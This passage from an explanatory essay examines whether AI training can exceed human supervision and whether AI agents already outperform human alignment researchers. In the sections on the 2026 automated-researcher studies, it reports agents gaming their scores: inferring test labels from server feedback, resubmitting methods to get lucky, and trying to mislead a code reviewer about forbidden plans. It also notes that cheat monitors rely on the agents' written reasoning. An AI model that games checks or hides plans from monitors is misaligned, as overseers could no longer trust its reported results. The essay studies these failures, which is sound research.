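A model may learn what its judge was trying to teach, whereas the argument for a ceiling has so far assumed that it learns exactly what the judge would approve. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one to stand in for a future model more capable than people.

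The experiment has three stages. The researchers first train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy. They use it to label new examples, errors included, and train the large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out what it could have achieved. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures where the large model ends up between the other two:

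PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as a student trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. The same PGR can describe gains of different sizes. If the ceiling were 62%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean a gain of one percentage point instead of ten. AI agents and human alignment researchers later competed to get the highest PGR.

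The students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Students did worse on chess puzzles, where those with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When students predicted which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

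Burns and colleagues explain the successes by noting that next-token prediction had already taught the large model a great deal about language, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. The supervisor's mistakes were also hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although training pushed them to agree. With unlimited data, the student would in principle learn to reproduce every error, and its PGR would fall to zero. Some students began to get worse partway through training because they were learning these errors.

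The researchers reduced this copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), is consistent with these results. It proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, and it advises against training too long on weak labels.

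Burns and colleagues also tried a version of Leike's plan in which each generation of models helps align the next. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still. This helped considerably in chess, but only a little on language tasks in early tests and not at all in predicting people's preferences. The last result is the most relevant to process supervision, because a model that predicts people's preferences usually stands in for the human judge during training.

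Two differences between this experiment and human supervision may make the results too optimistic. The large models had read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no one has written at a superhuman level for future models to read. Future models will also know a great deal about how people think, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors much more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. For example, if people consistently mistake confident writing for sound argument, a model could learn that error from their labels and repeat it more reliably than they do.

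Weak supervision of this kind adds no new ability. The ceiling in the PGR formula is whatever the large model can do with correct labels, and most of that comes from prediction training. A reader of the Alignment Forum post *thoughts on process based supervision* similarly said that the results of supervising an AI system's plans could depend on whether the system's abilities came from reinforcement learning or from learning without labels. A judge of modest ability might get excellent research out of a model that already has the necessary understanding. If the model lacks that understanding, the judge can provide it only through steps the judge can recognise.

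### Strengthening the judge

Another way to raise the ceiling is to help the judge recognise more. Uesato and colleagues thought process supervision would need this to be competitive in general. Their example was computer chip design, where software can optimise a layout for size and power consumption without anyone understanding it, but a person approving each design choice would need detailed expertise.

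*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds up answers to hard problems from answers to easier ones. In a simple version described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a person answers a question with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the resulting answer. The person then works with the improved model on harder questions, and the process repeats.

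For example, a judge might have to decide whether a training method has made a model more honest. She could ask an assistant model whether the test measured honesty, whether the analysis code counted the lies correctly, and whether the tested model could have recognised the test. She then combines the answers into a conclusion she might not have reached alone. Training teaches the assistant to give such conclusions directly, so in the next round it can help her with a larger question that includes this one. Each round of training is still imitation, but the assistant learns to imitate a person helped by an assistant that keeps improving.

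Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently without any external reward, but only in algorithmic environments, where problems tend to divide cleanly into smaller ones. Ought regarded dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own as the fundamental problem for any process-based system, and it is unclear how much of alignment research can be divided this way. In the honesty example, the judge has to think to ask whether the tested model could recognise the test. If neither she nor the assistant thinks of this question, her conclusion can be wrong even if every answer she gets is correct.

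## What does training on outcomes add to research skill?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't need a judge, so it can reinforce a step that nobody would have approved in advance. The clearest example of a system surpassing human skill this way comes from the board game Go.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played Move 37, began with imitation. Its developers trained one neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They trained another to predict the winner from any position. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using one network to suggest moves and the other to evaluate the resulting positions. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016.

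DeepMind then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its network. This search usually picks a stronger move than the network would alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's move choices and the winner. The improved network guides the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

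For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network to predict expert moves from records of human games. It got 60.4% of them right, better than any earlier published result. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves, but it played much better and beat the one trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and it eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

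Another version, AlphaGo Master, is a closer parallel to today's language models because its training started with imitation of human games. It otherwise used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play did not keep it at human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11. The human start may have held Master back, although Master also relied on hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

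Much of this strength depended on search during play, which the network had learned to guide very well through reinforcement learning. With search, the larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, on a scale like the one used in chess. Without search, playing only the move to which its network gave the highest probability, it had a rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the version that beat Fan Hui.

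### What Go has and research lacks

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of the game, so it could work out the consequences of any move without playing it. Nobody has such rules for what a language model will do after a change to its training, so researchers have to make the change and observe the result.

Go also has a definite score under the formal scoring system that Silver and colleagues used to train the program. Scores in alignment research are noisier. If a model answers honestly on 75% of 500 test questions, chance alone will typically move its score by about two percentage points, so a reward based on that score will partly reinforce luck.

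Scoring a game of Go also takes almost no time or compute. AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games in about three days. If an alignment experiment took one hour, running 4.9 million of them one after another would take about 560 years.

Self-play also gives a model successes to learn from at every skill level, because each game has a winner and the opponent improves at the same rate as the model. An open research problem doesn't get easier for a weaker model, so the model may fail at every attempt and get nothing to learn from.

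These differences help explain why developers don't train language models from scratch by trial and error. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a random model would almost never produce a correct answer, because there are so many possible texts. Training therefore starts from a model that already writes sensible text, which makes success possible but may also keep its output close to what it would have written anyway.

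### How rare a solution can training find?

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k. A model attempts a problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a solution that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1,000 is about 63%. For a solution that it produces once in a billion attempts, pass@1,000 is about one in a million.

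In practice, researchers don't know *p*. They draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* samples would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one correct sample out of four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The same arithmetic determines what training can reinforce. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares every attempt with the group:

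advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a blind spot, because the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

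If a model solves a problem once per 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts includes a correct solution 0.8% of the time. A developer who trains on thousands of such problems will get some successes to reinforce. If the model succeeds once per billion attempts, the developer would need about 125 million groups for each success.

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce. They used mathematics, programming and questions about images to compare models before and after this training. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

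One of their experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family and followed its results on a set of test problems as training continued:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model solved nearly three times as many problems on the first attempt, but fewer within 256 attempts. Training had narrowed the range of approaches it tried. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

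Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, and read its solutions to the hardest ones left. Of the six problems they could assess, five had at least one sound solution. That is a small sample, but the results in programming were similar, and guessing almost never produces a program that passes all its tests.

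Imitation did better on this measure. When developers trained a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, pass@k rose at every number of attempts. The small model had learned approaches that it couldn't find alone. But this method needs a stronger teacher, which doesn't exist for research that nobody can yet do.

If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning could also weaken Leike's plan to sample a huge number of alignment ideas and pick out the best. A trained model would produce more good ideas than the base model if each were sampled ten times, but if each were sampled a million times, the best idea might come from the base model.

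### Evidence of solutions beyond the base model

Later researchers have disputed how general this finding is. ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for longer than usual, reported solutions that the base model could not find, and Cai and colleagues cite such results as the more optimistic side of the debate. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their results.

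Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that the order of training was responsible. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and tried both orders on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 rose in both cases, but pass@32 fell when reinforcement learning followed the worked solutions and rose when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. Starting directly from one early version of the model raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%.

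This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and some base models in the earlier study didn't catch up until they had hundreds. Bansal and colleagues' model was also very weak, so it had more to learn. Direct reinforcement learning did less well on harder problems, and adding mathematical text to the prediction stage increased the benefit of direct reinforcement learning more than making the model four times larger did.

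Other experiments tested whether reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they were trained on, and found expressions with structures absent from their training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after training, at up to 512 attempts. If the starting model had mastered the component skills, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. If the starting model had memorised solutions to the combined problems, it caught up with the trained model after 32 attempts.

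Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it has already mastered. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning, while models that could do every part but had seen no combined examples didn't improve. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found the same with three small models. A model could carry out each operation reliably and still learn nothing if it never happened to produce a complete solution during training. A modest number of combined examples was enough for it to start learning.

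Qu uses these results to argue that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them correctly, it first needs easier combinations or a few examples. If it lacks some of those skills, it has to acquire them another way. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles the conflicting studies similarly. It found gains at 128 attempts only when earlier training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

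This is the most convincing account of the dispute as of 2026, and it makes the line between amplifying and discovering less sharp. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step argument right 20% of the time, it will produce the whole argument about once in 10 million attempts, too rarely for training on that problem directly to work. But it will solve two-step problems 4% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will complete the ten-step argument about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would have needed an impractical number of samples to produce the whole argument.

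*Composition-RL* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model reached 74% accuracy on three-part problems after practising on two-part problems, compared with 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the parts have to be varied. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising single steps gave little or no help with tasks that mix different skills, because the model also has to learn how to move from one skill to another.

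When a model can't solve a set of problems by itself, a little imitation can help reinforcement learning get started. Cai and colleagues found the problems that a model failed to solve in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. For an unsolved problem in alignment, someone would have to supply the equivalent of those 20 solutions, perhaps from easier problems in the same area.

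Almost all of these experiments used problems with known answers and models far smaller than frontier models. They show what can happen but are weak evidence about the limits of the much larger training runs at AI companies.

The dispute is also less decisive for the comparison with people than it may appear, because a model can surpass human researchers without going beyond what its base model can do. Suppose a base model has a one-in-10,000 chance, on each attempt, of writing a proof that no mathematician has found. In 30,000 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of writing the proof at least once, and a program that checks proofs can pick it out. Reinforcement learning that raised the chance per attempt to one in two would only be sharpening the model, but the model would then be a superhuman mathematician on that problem. Sharpening would matter even more for work that no program can check,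 because nobody can read 30,000 attempts.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the part of research that most resembles Go. A computer can apply exact rules to accept or reject a proof written in the language of the proof checker Lean, with very little compute. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

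In May, another internal OpenAI model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. This is the best-verified of the company's results described here, because OpenAI had sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who worked through the argument and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

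On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results. The company said each one solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. The results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Quartz (2026) reported that the August release included a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs in Lean with no unproved steps.

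After a Lean check, people only have to verify that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. The release makes this easier because, as noze's article notes, a reader only has to compare twelve formal statements with the claims. But the release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun when the article appeared.

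The announcement also includes only successes. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relayed OpenAI's claim that each problem had cost less than $2,000, and remarked that the company had not said how many problems it spent that much on without solving them. Ten successes out of 20 attempts would show much more reliable skill than ten out of 1,000, though even the lower rate would be useful in mathematics, where a program can discard the failures.

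Mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems for decades, but it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to solving them. A larger model may have learned more mathematics from prediction alone, and a budget of up to $2,000 allows a long search on each problem. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same budget and proof checker and count how many of the ten problems it solved. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by over 2,000 points without search, which suggests that search matters here too.

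### Faster training code

Speeding up training code is a second kind of checkable research, and it is closer to everyday machine learning work. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

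These are Anthropic's own figures for its own models. The company warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that training real models doesn't speed up by the same amount. The comparison with people is also limited, because it gives the time a person needs to reach a 4-times speed-up but not how far a person could get in a week or a month. Still, the gap is so large that the newer model very probably beats a skilled researcher who has one working day.

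This task suits outcome-based reinforcement learning because it has a fixed goal, a clock and an automatic test for mistakes, so training on similar tasks probably helped. But the two Claude models are a year apart, and developers may also have changed the model's size, training text and reinforcement learning in that time. The model can also search during the test by timing each version of the code and keeping the fastest. The improvement from 3 to 52 times therefore reflects the combined effect of this search and any changes between the models.

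Anthropic's results are weaker when nobody has set the goal. In one test, the company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

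### Which parts of alignment research have a score?

A usable reward has to be computed automatically, with few resources, and be hard to earn without doing the work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, while a model trained to imitate human preferences makes errors that another model can exploit.

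Much of the engineering in alignment research meets this standard. A program can check whether the code for an experiment runs correctly and measure how long it takes. It can also check whether a model reproduces a published result from the original code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Reproducing results is ordinary work that researchers in a small field rarely have time for.

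Some research questions also have a numerical measure of success. In weak-to-strong training, that measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), which AI agents have already worked on raising. Past experiments supply recorded results to train on, as they did for Wen and colleagues' forecaster. Lean could check proofs about the behaviour of simplified AI systems.

Researchers can also create tasks they can score by planting flaws in models. For example, they might train a model to lie about one subject, then reward an AI auditor for identifying that subject. Reinforcement learning could make the auditor better at this than any person, because the auditor can practise on thousands of models with known flaws. But it would practise only on the kinds of flaw that researchers had thought to plant.

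Scores of this kind are less noisy than human opinions, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that they usually capture quality only narrowly and that successes may be rare. Both problems grow with the size of the task. Testing a bug fix takes seconds, while testing a new way to detect deception might take weeks and produce a single, narrow score.

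## Have AI systems already outperformed human alignment researchers?

AI agents have already scored higher than human researchers on some alignment problems that a program can grade, according to two studies Anthropic published in 2026. In a third study, by researchers outside the company, agents worked on two open-ended research questions with no score to raise, and the experts who set the questions rejected both answers. None of the three studies gave people and agents the same task, time and feedback, so the size of the agents' lead is hard to judge.

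### Nine agents with a weak supervisor

The first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, appeared in April 2026. Leike is a co-author, and Jiaxin Wen also led the 2025 study on forecasting the results of AI research. The team worked on the same problem as Burns and colleagues, which is how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

To set a human baseline, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap, a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Within five days, after 800 agent-hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

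The weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the strong one, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Both are small enough that a training run takes under two hours. Each item in the main dataset contains two chatbot responses, and the model has to pick the better one. Some test items came from the same collections as the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), and others from two different collections (RM-Bench and RewardBench 2).

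Each agent had a sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it could write code and train models. The agents started with working code for the methods the two authors had tuned, and they shared their findings on a forum. The correct labels stayed on a separate server. An agent could send predictions to the server as often as it liked and got back a PGR each time.

### How one of the methods works

The simplest method that Wen and colleagues describe reached 0.68. It trains the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model is most confident about, then on all the examples at half the learning rate, so that the later, less reliable labels change the model less.

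A method called EM Posterior reached 0.78. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the correct labels, and improving the model that produces the estimates.

The method first prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better response in each pair, using several wordings and both response orders, and turns the answers into a probability. It then estimates how often the weak model is right on different kinds of item, such as those where the weak model has little confidence. Because there are no correct labels to check against, it chooses the error rates that make the weak model's actual labels most probable.

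It then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model gives response A a probability *a* of being better, but the weak model has chosen B. If the weak model is right with probability *r* on items of this kind, whichever response is better, Bayes' rule gives

probability that A is better = *a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

If *a* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.6, the result is about 0.73, so the method overrules the weak model. If *r* is 0.95, the result is about 0.17, and the weak model's choice stands. The strong model trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels. Training makes its predictions more accurate, so the method uses them to estimate the weak model's errors again and runs the cycle a second time.

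### Mathematics, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues held out two other datasets, in which the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. They applied two of the agents' methods to these datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

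The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. This can happen when the strong model favors neither response. In the formula, *a* is then 0.5 and the probability that A is better is 1 − *r*, so the method never overrules a weak model that is right more than half the time. Wen and colleagues report that Sonnet 4's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly by asking the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

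The production-scale trial used EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the full study, well below the best result of 0.97. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the best method would perform at that scale, although Anthropic describes it as a trial of the agents' most effective method.

### Ways around the scoring

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents used the scores the server returned to infer the correct labels for individual test items. Others trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

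Wen and colleagues had not predicted these exploits, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. A milder problem remains, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and see how each change affected the test score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test data more like practice data. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 0.97, and they suggest that the best method was a real improvement, though of uncertain size.

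### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. The paper version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents now ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their task was to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

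For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted it for scoring. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents then tried again, and could see one another's methods and scores.

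The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, it measured the share *c* of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, and then took the geometric mean:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A method that closed half the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 50%, but one that closed 80% of the gap on two and none on the third would score zero. Methods also failed if the model became significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

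Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in ways the agents had not been able to practise for. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every test with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

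These checks are more convincing than those in the April study, but the capability check was fairly loose. After training, the models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with so few test questions, their check could rule out only a collapse in capability.

A monitor that checked the agents' transcripts flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the study doesn't report any of them as its best method. The true number may be higher, because the monitor relied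 partly on the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its plans to cheat, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

In the August study, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The data company Surge AI recruited the researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to write a plan for a training method, including where the data would come from. Chen and colleagues then carried out each plan, training the model three times with different random seeds. On all seven behaviours, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

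But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. A method that raised two benchmarks and slightly lowered a third would score zero, and only an agent could correct the problem in another attempt. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. It shouldn't have taken them so long if their advantage came mainly from better initial ideas. Most of it probably came from feedback and repeated attempts, although the best of several human ideas is harder to beat than a typical one. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison.

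The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 scores for each behaviour, some of which were high by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest would typically be about eight points too high. The methods did differ in quality, so the real error is probably smaller, but it still favours the agents.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which human ideas one counts. In Anthropic's chart for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs of their search, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

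Those two methods were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it had given when asked neutrally. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so the model would learn to correct only the falsehoods. The researcher's version concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure.

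It is less clear whether the agents' lead would make a model behave better in practice. The study compared the agents with people only on the benchmarks whose scores the agents had been trying to raise. Its tests on unseen benchmarks and with Petri compared the agents' methods with an untrained model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports Petri scores, which rate bad behaviour from 1 to 10, for the winning method and one from the middle of the agents' leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the middle method 5.4 and the winner 5.7, and the difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. The result was similar for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, with scores of 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The pattern is tentative because only a few methods were tested,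 on two behaviours. If it is general, a human idea that came second to an agent's on the benchmarks could be just as good in conversation.

In the April study, the two authors who provided the human baseline could repeat their experiments and see the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote the study of open-ended questions, call this a "bounded human comparison". The two authors tuned four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If each author had worked eight hours a day for all seven days, they would have put in 112 hours in total, compared with 800 for the agents. The authors also had less reason than an outside competitor to make their baseline as strong as possible.

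People would need to do much better than they did in either study to match the agents on cost. The August agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, plus computing, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Even if a person with feedback could find equally good methods, a laboratory could afford many more hours of the agents' work. These agents may therefore already exceed human researchers on problems of this kind, in the weakest sense of doing more work of the same quality.

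### What people had already decided

Before the agents could search for a method, people had to decide what would count as success. In the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the right behaviour. They also chose to combine several benchmarks. In an experiment where one team of agents worked on prompt injection with only a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

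The researchers also had to anticipate that a method could score well by making the model refuse more requests. In week-long searches on two larger models, they scored ten kinds of harm at once and rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller of the two, with 32 billion parameters, the best method to pass this check scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method overall reached 48.0, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests, and without the check the researchers would have reported it as the best.

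People designed the measurements in both studies, and that design is a large part of alignment research. This limits the claim that agents have outperformed alignment researchers. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

### Did the agents need human direction?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people should also give the agents research directions. In the April study, agents that were each assigned a different direction reached more than four times the human baseline. Agents without directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached almost three times the baseline. Clark, in *Import AI 454*, quotes one of the directions, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels).

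In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, some teams of five agents got a different human idea for each agent, some got a single idea to share, and others got none. The teams with no human idea scored highest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

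One reason for the difference is that the April agents got only a topic, while the August agents got a complete plan and were told to carry it out faithfully before changing it. Detailed plans had not helped in April either. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse because they wasted time on many ideas that sounded sensible but didn't work.

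The August plans also failed to keep the search varied. The mix of methods started with an entropy of 1.9 bits in teams with five different ideas and 1.5 bits in teams with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Converging early may have done less harm in August, because researchers had already published good remedies for behaviours such as sycophancy. In weak-to-strong training, the best earlier methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so agents that all chose a familiar approach could miss larger improvements.

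The August agents also had human ideas to work from, since both groups had read the same survey of published research. Chen and colleagues say their experiment tests only whether a person needs to set the direction. The April result is less certain because it comes from comparing one team of nine agents with one other team. Together, the studies suggest that a short hint can help when agents would otherwise all try the same thing, but that agents with a score and a good library gain little from a researcher's detailed plan.

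### A weaker model trains a stronger one

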